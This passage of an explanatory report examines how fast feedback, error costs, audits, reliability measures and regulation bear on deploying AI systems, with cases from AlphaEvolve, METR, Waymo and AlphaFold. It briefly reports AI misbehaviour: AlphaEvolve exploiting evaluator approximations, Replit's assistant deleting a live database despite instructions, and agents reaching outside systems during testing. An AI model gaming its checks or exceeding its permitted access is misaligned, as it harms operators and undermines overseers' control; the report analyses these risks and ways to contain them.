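
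The remedy is to build copies of the websites, which takes a lot of work. A mathematics exercise needs only a question and a checker. According to the podcast *How a Two-Agent Trick Unlocked Large-Scale Training for Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a computer-use exercise needs a clear instruction, a virtual machine that starts in the same state across thousands of attempts, and a program that inspects the machine afterwards. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that AI companies outsource much of this routine engineering. Patel expects rapid progress once AI systems can build accurate copies themselves.

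He is more pessimistic about building a business, winning court cases or helping a candidate win an election. Attempts at these tasks have to take place in the real world, the results take months or years, and nobody can rerun an election 1,000 times with one speech changed to see which speech mattered.

Computer-use results support part of this argument. OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks, runs in virtual machines that developers can copy and reset. When researchers released it in 2024, the best model completed about 12% of the tasks and people completed about 72%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported about 73% for Claude Opus 4.6 on a corrected version of the benchmark. Patel's theory predicts fast progress in such an environment, though better vision could also explain the improvement. His complaint about slow progress applies better to live websites, where agents encounter pop-ups, changed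 layouts and security checks.

ShellBench, the test of personal assistants, shows that replayable environments have limits. A team has to think of a situation like the overlooked school pickup before it can build an exercise around it. One model's score also varied widely between software environments, so practice on a copied website may not carry over fully to the real one. None of these results separates the effect of replayability from other causes. A direct test would train similar models, some on many copied sites and others on few, then compare them on live sites.

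Patel's explanation also has rivals. The blogger yusu, in *Computer Use*, treats the difficulty as a modern case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find effortless. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher at Anthropic, told Patel in an earlier interview that he had expected slightly better computer use by then, but regarded the lag as temporary. (Whether skills learned on replayable tasks carry over to elections and businesses is a question for the section on open-ended general capability.)

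### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how much a system can do with fast, automatic scores. It searches for better computer programs in a loop:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and gives it a score.
2. The system selects some of the better programs found so far and shows them to a language model.
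3. The language model proposes changed versions.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each version.
5. The system keeps the best ones and returns to step 2.

The loop improves the collection of programs and leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this with TTT-Discover, which trains the model on the problem being solved.

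Georgiev and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. They mostly asked it for programs that search for a solution, rather than for the solution itself. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates that takes little compute. On one fairly easy problem, the cheapest way to beat the best published result was to use a small language model many times, at a total cost of a few dollars. Running 20 parallel threads instead of two gave results sooner but took more model calls in total.

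Better proposals can partly make up for slower scoring. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of samples from a language model and needed evaluations that took no more than 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can work with thousands of samples, so each evaluation can run for hours on many processors.

The first results came from mathematics and from Google's own computers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It also reported speeding up one calculation by 23%, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on a method from 1969. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it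 in 20%.

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed uses in chip design, DNA sequencing and electricity grids. In the grid project, AlphaEvolve increased how often a separate neural network found a workable solution, from 14% of cases to over 88%. In another, it took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's short-term storage, compared with months for a human team. Google DeepMind reported these figures itself and chose which projects to describe.

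In November 2026 Google described a related method for designing quantum circuits that today's quantum computers are too small to run. Teams of agents based on Gemini 4 looked for quantum algorithms that need fewer resources. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) reports that an idea could enter the teams' shared notebook only after Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, had verified it. The estimated resources needed for a circuit for studying nuclear fusion fell by a factor of 11.8. Exame's *IA do Google reduz em até 290 vezes recursos exigidos por cálculo* (2026) reports a factor of 290 for a smaller routine. Both factors refer to the number of error-corrected quantum bits multiplied by the number of one resource-intensive type of operation. The proofs establish that the circuits do what the specification requires within the stated resources,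 but nobody has shown how they perform on hardware.

A fast loop can still take a long time to set up. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed a few hours to set up each problem, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The details of the search may matter less. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple methods did about as well as complex ones on mathematical bounds if both searched the same set of possible programs. In agent design tasks with noisy scores, every automated method chose designs that did worse than a simple majority vote.

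Georgiev and colleagues also found that AlphaEvolve works best when the answer combines standard ideas and the score improves smoothly as attempts get closer to it. It is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea. Even within mathematics, results are much less reliable without a dependable automatic score. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which uses another AI component to check its solutions, attempted 700 open problems in December 2025. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that of the 200 answers clear enough to evaluate, 68.5% were wrong and 6.5% were useful.

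### The expenditure horizon

If scores are quick and plentiful, a team might expect more spending to bring more improvement. METR (2026) tested this in July by comparing what people and AI agents achieve with the same budget. They achieve equal improvement at a budget METR calls the agent's expenditure horizon. The agent gives better value than people below that budget and worse value above it.

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes.

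To estimate the cost of human progress, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. These records took 142 hours in total and produced a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates to match the contributors' reports. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

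The agents started from record 78, set in March 2026, with a training time of 85.56 seconds. Each run had a budget of $10,000 over five days. Agents could score their work as often as they liked and had 32 processors for experiments. Whenever an agent claimed progress, METR later reran its solution at least 40 times, because training times vary from one training run to the next.

| Model | Speed-up after reruns | Expenditure horizon |
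|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

METR ran six models, and four of them, including GPT-5.2, had positive horizons, which ranged from $600 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress during their runs, but they had only selected timings that were favorable by chance.

At METR's rate, $10,000 of human work would buy a speed-up of about 4%, well over twice what the best agent achieved. The agents still had money left when they ran short of good ideas. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution, mostly by adjusting the same few settings. The contest's maintainer estimated that he could accept about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's. He rejected changes fitted too closely to the contest's exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before the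 finish. One human contributor said that a lack of ideas, rather than of computing, had limited people too.

The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% speed-up costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR's estimate probably leaves out some human work, such as the research papers that contributors drew on. The agents may also look worse than they should because METR thinks its setup used experiments inefficiently, and experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the agents' costs. But METR doubts that cheaper experiments would raise the maximum speed-up.

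The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, or people working with AI. The contest also covers only one problem, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* points out that it misses improvements whose effects depend on a model's size. The result is still good evidence that fast scoring didn't make up for a lack of new ideas in the models tested.

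Agents can be very cheap on tasks they can complete. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon at about 3% of the cost of a person. But a team should check whether extra spending still produces improvement before assuming that a low price per attempt will make a target affordable.

### Theories and treatments

Scientific theories can take centuries to score. If the Earth orbits the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift position during the year. As Patel recounts in an essay on scientific progress, ancient Greek astronomers rejected the idea partly because they saw no such shift. Friedrich Bessel first measured one in 1838, almost 300 years after Copernicus published his version of the theory.

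A faster score could have favoured the wrong theory. Patel says Copernicus's circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, so a verifier that checked predictions against the data of 1543 would have scored Ptolemy's system higher. Astronomers changed their minds before stellar parallax was measured in 1838, but they relied on judgements that nobody knows how to write down as a rule.

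Scientific ideas can sometimes be verified quickly. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet must be, and astronomers found Neptune almost exactly there in 1846. Astronomers also tried to explain Mercury's odd orbit with an unknown planet, which they named Vulcan, but it didn't exist. Einstein's general relativity correctly explained the orbit in 1915. The same kind of reasoning was quickly confirmed for Neptune but misled astronomers about Mercury for decades, so a team couldn't have reliably scored the method in advance.

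Medical outcomes are often slow to appear and noisy. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) includes clinical medicine among the fields that often lack cheap, clear and low-noise evaluators. Suppose a new treatment cuts the share of patients who die within five years from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial comparing two treatments needs about 6,400 patients, split evenly between two groups, and takes at least five years.

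### Ways to shorten the loop

| Method | How it saves time | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | A team can copy it, reset it and run it faster than the real world | The system relies on behaviour that exists only in the simulator |
| Historical replay | The outcomes of past cases are already known | The records omit what would have happened after a different action, and the model may already know the outcomes |
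| Early indicator | It changes long before the final outcome | An action can improve the indicator and worsen the outcome |

Simulators fail most often where they simplify. Some of the problems Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve required a function to be positive everywhere. A program can test this only at selected points, and AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited such approximations instead of finding a genuine solution. An agent trained on a copy of a shop where nothing is ever out of stock won't learn what to do when an item is unavailable.

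METR had a problem with historical replay in earlier runs that started from the contest's twelfth record, set in November 2024. Claude Opus 4.7 said it would apply known improvements and named one from a later record, so the run partly tested its memory. METR avoided this by starting from a recent record, but that record already included some work by AI agents, which left fewer easy improvements.

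Old records are incomplete, even if the model has memorized none of them. A bank testing a lending system on past applications knows which borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't score a decision to lend to them.

Early indicators can be dangerous even when there is a plausible reason to trust them. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already reduced. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. An AI system trained to suppress irregular beats would have learned to prescribe those drugs.

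Teams can reduce these risks by continuing to collect some slow outcomes and comparing them with the quick scores. The comparison has to include actions that the new system favours, because an indicator that worked for the old actions may fail for the new ones.

### Next-day audits and 60-day disputes

Historical replay suits the refund system unusually well because, under the auditors' criterion, the correct action depends only on the policy and the records at the time of the decision, not on what the retailer did. Once auditors have settled the correct action for 1,000 past requests, a program can compare any number of new attempts with their answers. It can score sixteen attempts at each request, or 16,000 in total, with almost no delay, but it can't judge the messages to customers.

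The retailer should fill most of this collection with rare request types. Simple requests have a 2% error rate, so if errors occur at random, 16 attempts at one are all correct 72% of the time and give no signal. For a rare request, with a 15% error rate, this happens only 7% of the time.

Testing on past requests can't reveal a new kind of fraud or a fault in the live system, so the retailer still needs to audit new decisions. Suppose an update raises the error rate on simple requests from 2% to 5% (these rates and the audit figures below are illustrative). The system handles 200 simple requests a day, so it makes six extra errors daily. If auditors check 50 of those decisions each day, they should find about 25 errors in ten days instead of the usual ten, which is enough to signal a problem. By then the extra errors have cost $4,800, compared with $28,800 if the retailer waits 60 days for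 disputes.

Auditing 50 decisions a day at $5 each costs $7,500 a month, even in months when nothing goes wrong. The retailer could audit that many for a few weeks after each update and fewer at other times.

Disputes arrive too late to guide training, but they can reveal errors that auditors can't see. If a courier has been marking lost parcels as delivered, an auditor who relies on the courier's records will approve the system's handling of requests about those parcels, but some customers will later dispute the original payment with their banks. To use these disputes, the retailer has to record which version of the system and policy produced each decision, because a dispute that arrives in March may concern a version replaced in January.

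## Setting bounds on the harm from errors

The refund system gets 2% of simple requests and 15% of rare ones wrong, but the retailer needs more than these rates to decide whether to use it. A service that recommends films can be wrong half the time and still be useful, because a viewer who dislikes a film can turn it off, but a pharmacy that dispensed the wrong drug for 2% of prescriptions would soon have to close. A team therefore has to estimate how much harm its system's errors would do before it can decide how many to accept.

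### The break-even error rate

Suppose each automated decision saves an amount *s*, a wrong decision costs *L* on average, and the system is wrong at a rate *e*. The average gain per decision is

$$G = s - eL$$

which is positive only if *e* is below *s*/*L*. For the retailer, $4.50 ÷ $80 gives a break-even error rate of 5.6%, if staff make no errors themselves.

| | Requests per month | Saving | Cost of errors | Net result |
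|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three simple types | 6,000 | $27,000 | $9,600 | +$17,400 |
| About 200 rare types | 4,000 | $18,000 | $48,000 | −$30,000 |
| All requests | 10,000 | $45,000 | $57,600 | −$12,600 |

The retailer makes money if it lets the system decide only the simple types, but loses money if it lets the system decide everything. Changing the loss per error has the same effect as changing the error rate. If a wrong decision cost $8,000, as it might for a seller of industrial machinery, the break-even error rate would be 0.056%, and the seller would lose about $155 per decision even on the simple types.

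Staff also make errors. If their error rate is *h*, the system's error rate only has to stay below *h* + *s*/*L*. If staff get 10% of the rare requests wrong, the break-even rate for those requests rises to 15.6%, and the system gains $2,000 a month on them instead of losing $30,000. The retailer should therefore audit its staff's decisions before it rejects the system for being wrong 15% of the time.

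### What makes an error expensive

The $80 is an average, which can hide rare, very large losses. Suppose one wrong decision in 10,000 exposes customers' payment details and costs $1 million. This adds $100 to the average loss and lowers the break-even rate from 5.6% to 2.5%. With 120 wrong decisions a month, such an event would happen about once in seven years, so the retailer could have excellent results for years before the first one. If a $1 million loss would bankrupt the company, it should not rely on the average, and it would be better to give the system no access to payment details.

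Benchmarks usually count all failures equally. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two hypothetical file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One sometimes puts a file in the wrong folder, and the other sometimes permanently deletes shared documents. The paper also lists real incidents, including one in which Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. The damage from such a deletion depends largely on whether there is a backup.

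A delay can make some errors reversible. The retailer can correct a wrong refusal by apologising and paying, but it will rarely recover money sent to a fraudster. Suppose it holds every decision overnight, and automatic checks catch half of the wrong ones at a cost of $10 each. The average loss falls to $45 and the break-even rate rises to 10%, but every honest customer waits an extra day.

Errors also do more harm the longer they go unnoticed, because the system keeps repeating them. In the refund example, daily audits therefore limited the damage from a bad update much better than waiting for disputes.

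Finally, errors may be correlated, because ten copies of one model tend to make the same mistake, whereas ten members of staff make different ones. Suppose the system handles simple requests perfectly for 49 months, and then a courier changes its delivery codes and the system misreads every record for a month. The average error rate over the 50 months is still 2%, but that one month has 6,000 wrong decisions. If the errors were independent, most months would have between 100 and 140. The 6,000 wrong decisions cost $480,000, which is nearly 18 months of savings.

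The retailer could limit this kind of loss by automatically suspending the system whenever the daily share of approvals moves far outside its usual range. If the suspension took effect after one day, the courier's change would cost about $16,000.

### When human review pays

The retailer could let the system decide most of the rare requests and pass the rest to staff, who we assume decide them correctly at the usual $5 each. The table compares this option with leaving all 4,000 rare requests to staff. The numbers of errors avoided in the third and fourth rows are illustrative.

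| Rare requests passed to staff | Errors avoided | Net monthly result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −$30,000 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 150 | −$23,000 |
| The 1,000 the system is least sure of | 500 | +$5,000 |
| The 2,000 the system is least sure of | 560 | +$4,800 |
| All 4,000 | 600 | −$2,000 |

Reviewing the second thousand costs $5,000 and avoids $4,800 in losses from errors, so it isn't quite worth doing. If staff decide everything, the retailer pays for the system and gets nothing from it.

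The profit in the third row depends on the system being less confident when it is wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues found that it often isn't. They asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. On τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents issue refunds and change bookings, most models' ratings were no better than chance at separating right from wrong results. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had some success. Most models did somewhat better on GAIA, which tests general assistants on tasks involving web browsing and files. The τ-bench result comes from only 26 tasks, so it is weak evidence about any particular model. The retailer should still test the confidence ratings on its own requests before relying on them. It could also use a simple rule to select requests for review, such as flagging those with a missing record or a high price.

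A cheaper form of review is to have staff look over the system's decisions and redo only the ones that seem wrong. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this choice mathematically. If staff always redo a decision correctly, the value of reviewing it simplifies to

$$V = e\,\varphi\,(L - C) - R$$

Here *φ* is the share of errors that the reviewer notices, *C* is the cost of redoing a decision and *R* is the cost of the review. If *L* is $80 and *C* is $5, a reviewer who notices every error saves $1.50 per simple request and $11.25 per rare one. A $1 review pays for itself on rare requests if the reviewer notices at least 9% of the errors, but automating the rare types is profitable only if the reviewer notices about 76% or more.

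Reviewers may notice far fewer errors. Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases alone and with an AI system's output. A case counted as a success only if the diagnosis matched the experts' on all 14 conditions. The clinician alone succeeded in 17 cases (44.7%), the AI system alone in 14 (36.8%), and the clinician with the AI system in 15 (39.5%). With the AI system, the clinician took about a third less time and, according to the model, noticed only 9% of its errors. That estimate depends on the one additional case in which the clinician with the AI system succeeded, compared with the AI system alone. The model also assumes that the clinician never replaced a right AI answer with a wrong one. The example shows how to estimate the share of errors noticed from real data, but it is far too small to show what that share usually is.

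Better AI can also make review worse. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a worker who does the task alone succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system succeeds 65% of the time. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. If the worker hands the task over without checking, they lose 10% of 14, or 1.4 units, and save the one unit of effort the task takes, so a worker who is bad at checking does the task alone. If the AI system improves to 70%, the worker's loss falls to 0.7 units, and handing the task over becomes the rational choice. The employer then loses 5% of 26, or 1.3 units, and gets back only 0.3 units because it values the worker's effort at 30%, so it is worse off with the better system.

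Paying for careful checking can help, if the employer can observe it. The retailer could put some decisions it knows to be wrong among those under review and record how many each reviewer catches. This would also give it a direct estimate of *φ*.

### Whether agents have become more reliable

An average error rate doesn't show whether a system fails on the same cases every time. To measure this and other aspects of reliability, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the 26 τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA. Each model attempted each task five times. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, or made tools fail at random.

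For each task, they took the share *q* of the five runs that succeeded and scored the consistency of the results as

$$c = (2q - 1)^2$$

They then averaged this score over all the tasks. An agent that always succeeds on 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while one that succeeds 60% of the time on every task scores 0.04. Both succeed equally often, but the retailer could avoid giving the first agent the requests it fails, whereas the second would give different answers to customers with identical claims.

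Reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which accompanies the study, lists accuracies from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 models, but overall reliability scores only from 0.69 to 0.87. The reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and predictability, which is how well an agent's confidence matches its results. Newer models improved moderately on τ-bench but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

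The size of the difference depends partly on how the score works. Even the least accurate model scored 0.92 for robustness, which left little room for improvement, and a model that nearly always fails counts as consistent. About three quarters of the difference between the least and most reliable models comes from predictability. Predictability partly measures accuracy, because an agent that always claims to be certain gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. Reliability apart from accuracy therefore improved even less than the overall score suggests.

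The most accurate model scored 0.85 for the consistency of its results. An agent would get this score if it had the same result in all five runs on about three quarters of its tasks and a different result in one of the five runs on the rest. Rabanser and colleagues argue that how much this inconsistency matters depends on whether a person checks the work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but may be unacceptable if it acts alone.

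They scored harm separately, because an average can hide rare disasters. Their measure multiplies how often an agent breaks a rule by how severe the violations are. Recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. GPT-4o judged the severity, and a severe violation counted only four times as much as a minor one. A $1 million leak costs 12,500 times as much as an $80 refund, so the retailer would have to put its own costs into the calculation.

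### The cost of proof

A team also has to show that its system is below the error rate it can accept. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

for small *p*. After *n* trials without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 5.6%, the retailer needs about 54 correct decisions in a row. If a wrong decision costs $8,000, it needs about 5,300. A loss that is 100 times larger therefore needs 100 times as much evidence.

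Requiring zero errors is also a harsh test. A system with a 2% error rate, well below the 5.6% limit, gets through 54 decisions without an error only about a third of the time. Checking about 190 decisions and allowing up to five errors would be fairer. The 2% system passes this test about four times in five, while a system at the limit still passes less than 5% of the time.

Both calculations require independent trials that resemble real use. If all 54 decisions concern parcels lost by the same courier, they may amount to little more than one trial. The evidence also weakens whenever the team updates the system or the requests change.

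RAND, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in its 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

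Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over that distance, so a comparison of deaths alone would still be weak. The company compares crashes that happen more often:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
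| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The figures in the first row imply about three crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. A count of three is consistent with a long-run average of up to about nine, which would still be roughly 85% below the benchmark. A large difference in safety takes far fewer miles to establish than a small one.

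The human figures come from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault. It raises the human benchmark for injuries to allow for an estimated 32% that go unreported to the police. It makes no such adjustment for the other two rows, which probably favours the human drivers.

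Waymo publishes the comparison, but the methods come from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers and their co-authors, and outsiders can download the data. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it doesn't show how Waymo's cars compare with a careful, sober driver. It also doesn't adjust for time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts have also noted that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver within their operational design domain, but they don't show how the cars would perform outside it.

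### Rules tied to a system's intended use

Regulators also base a developer's duties on what could go wrong in a particular use. The European Union's AI Act does this through a system's "intended purpose", the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A system for ranking job applicants is high-risk under the Act, but one that uses the same model to sort warehouse stock may not be. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve a suitable level of accuracy.

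Refund decisions aren't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. If the retailer used its system to judge which customers were creditworthy enough to pay in instalments, that would be a high-risk use. If it had bought the system for another purpose, this change could also make it take on the provider's duties. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

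In the United States, software can count as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers the intended use from labels, advertisements and other evidence, and sets stricter requirements for devices that pose greater risks. Revised quality-management requirements for manufacturers took effect on 2 February 2026.

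A narrow intended use can make a high-stakes target feasible. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist's interpretation. The authorisation covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with this eye disease. The maker could therefore test the system on a defined group of patients against a defined result. A maker generally has to submit new evidence to the FDA before adding another disease.

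People may still use a product for something its maker didn't intend. A statement of purpose limits harm much better if the product enforces it, for example by rejecting photographs that are too poor to assess.

### Bounds on training and testing

An agent that practises with real tools can do damage before its developer releases it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had reached other organisations' computer systems during testing. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer, and paused a wider range of work with its most capable models after another incident in September. Anthropic halted external cyber-security evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

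Even very rare behaviour becomes a problem when agents make millions of attempts. In the earlier example, a coding team made 4.32 million attempts in a month. If one attempt in a million does something harmful outside the test, the team should expect about four such events. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the team would need about three million attempts without an event. Making those attempts would be dangerous if the agents could reach real systems. Training can also increase the rate through reward hacking.

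A developer therefore has to limit what agents can reach before it has good evidence of how they behave. It can run them on machines with no route to the internet, give them passwords that work only on copied systems, and limit how many agents run at once. It also needs an alarm that doesn't depend on the agents' reports, and someone on duty with the authority to stop the run. These limits can fail too, so the developer should try to break them before relying on them.

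The retailer can do this cheaply. During training, the system can work on copied records with a payment tool that logs each refund but can't send money. Next, it can recommend decisions on new requests while staff continue to make them, so auditors can measure its errors before it can cause any losses. When it starts to make payments, the retailer could limit it to 50 decisions a day. Even if all 50 were wrong, the retailer would lose $4,000 a day at the usual loss of $80 each, provided that the payment tool also refuses any refund larger than the price of the order.

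## Choosing between a specialised system and a general model

A narrow target doesn't require a specialised system, because the retailer's payment tool can refuse refunds above the order price whatever kind of AI makes the decisions. The retailer could use a general model, which a developer has trained on broad data for many tasks, and give it only refund requests. It could also use a specialised system, which a team builds or trains for one task or a small family of tasks. There are several options in between, which differ in the data they need, what they cost and how much control they give.

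### Five ways to build the system

| Option | What the team supplies | Main costs | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt a general model | Instructions and a few examples | Writing and testing, then a fee per use | The team can change the instructions in minutes, but the provider can change or withdraw the model |
| Add tools and retrieval | Access to records and documents | Software work and longer inputs | The team decides what the model can look up and do |
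| Fine-tune the model | Worked examples or a verifier | Training runs and new tests | The team can shape habits that instructions don't fix |
| Distil a smaller model | Many inputs for a large model to answer | Running the large model, then training and hosting the small one | The team can keep one version on its own machines |
| Train from scratch | A very large set of task data | Research, computing and time | The team chooses every part and has to maintain it |

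With prompting alone, the retailer pastes its refund policy into the instructions. With retrieval, software finds relevant records or documents and adds them to the model's input. The retailer needs retrieval under every option, because a model can't learn from training whether a particular parcel arrived yesterday.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task. It works best for patterns that stay the same. If the retailer shortens its waiting period for lost parcels from 14 days to 10, it can update a prompt by editing one line, but a model fine-tuned on thousands of 14-day decisions may keep applying the old rule. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, gives 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb for fine-tuning a small model.

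In distillation, a large "teacher" model answers many inputs and a smaller "student" learns to reproduce the answers. The student can also learn the teacher's mistakes, so it helps to discard bad answers with a verifier before training.

A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, and the retailer's 120,000 requests a year are far too few for it to learn English, let alone the refund policy. Training from scratch makes more sense when the inputs are unlike ordinary text and a large archive of solved cases exists.

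### AlphaFold

Protein structure prediction is the best-known case. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists need the shape to understand what the protein does. Finding it by experiment can take months or years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence, with the help of related sequences and known structures. The input and output always have the same form.

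The system learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of about 170,000 structures contributed by biologists. DeepMind's paper, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, says that methods based on evolutionary history had benefited greatly from the growth of the archive and the rapid expansion of gene sequencing. The archive also removed the feedback delay, since a program can immediately compare a prediction with a stored structure. DeepMind trained the system for a few weeks on hardware equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors.

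Biologists had also agreed on a test, a blind experiment called CASP that has measured progress every two years since 1994 (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*). Competitors predict structures from sequences while other groups determine the same structures in the laboratory, and independent assessors then compare the two (*AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*). Competitors can't look up the answers because nobody has published them. Accuracy improved only slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and difficult proteins remained out of reach.

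*Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14* reports that AlphaFold2 averaged 0.88 out of 1 on 96 targets in the 2020 CASP round. The score is roughly the share of the protein's backbone that the prediction places correctly, averaged over four distance limits. The typical error was about 1.5 ångströms, close to the length of a bond between two carbon atoms. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports total scores of 244.0 for AlphaFold2 and 92.1 for the runner-up, on a scale that measures how far each entry stood above the average.

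AlphaFold was built to predict protein structures, a task with a clear goal, an archive of known structures that researchers had built over decades, and a quick way to test predictions. A researcher predicting whether a drug will help patients has no comparable archive or quick test.

AlphaGenome, a more recent scientific model that Google DeepMind released in June 2025, has a broader scope. It takes up to a million letters of DNA as input and predicts thousands of measurements, such as how active a gene is in a particular type of cell. Google DeepMind reported that it beat the best other model in 22 of 24 tests of sequence prediction. Many of the other models specialised in one kind of measurement. A system can therefore specialise in one field and still benefit from covering several related tasks.

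### Small language models in agents

NVIDIA's position paper argues that the same logic applies to ordinary software agents. It defines a small language model as one that runs fast enough for one user on a common consumer device, which in 2025 meant most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. An agent usually repeats a few kinds of request, such as extracting a date or filling in a form for another program. The paper says a small model can learn these tasks, and that serving one with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion.

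It proposes gradually moving an agent's work from a large model to small ones. The team records the agent's requests to the large model, removes private information, groups similar requests, and fine-tunes a small model on each group. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends using small models by default and large ones for complex reasoning, safety-critical judgement and long documents.

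One objection to using small models is that large models understand language better, so they will do better even on narrow tasks. The position paper argues that fine-tuning can close the gap and that agents break complex problems into simple parts. Much of its evidence is that new small models match older or mid-sized large ones, which doesn't show that they match the best large models of the same period. Some problems also divide into simple parts much more cleanly than others.

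The paper concedes more to an objection about unused capacity. A provider can keep its machines busy by serving thousands of customers with one general model, but a company with its own small model may not have enough work for it. The retailer gets a request about every four minutes. If each takes five seconds to process, a dedicated machine is busy only 2% of the time, and each decision costs about 50 times as much as it would on a fully used machine. This more than cancels a 10- to 30-fold saving. The retailer could solve this by using the machine for other work as well, if it has any.

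### OpenAI's programming comparison

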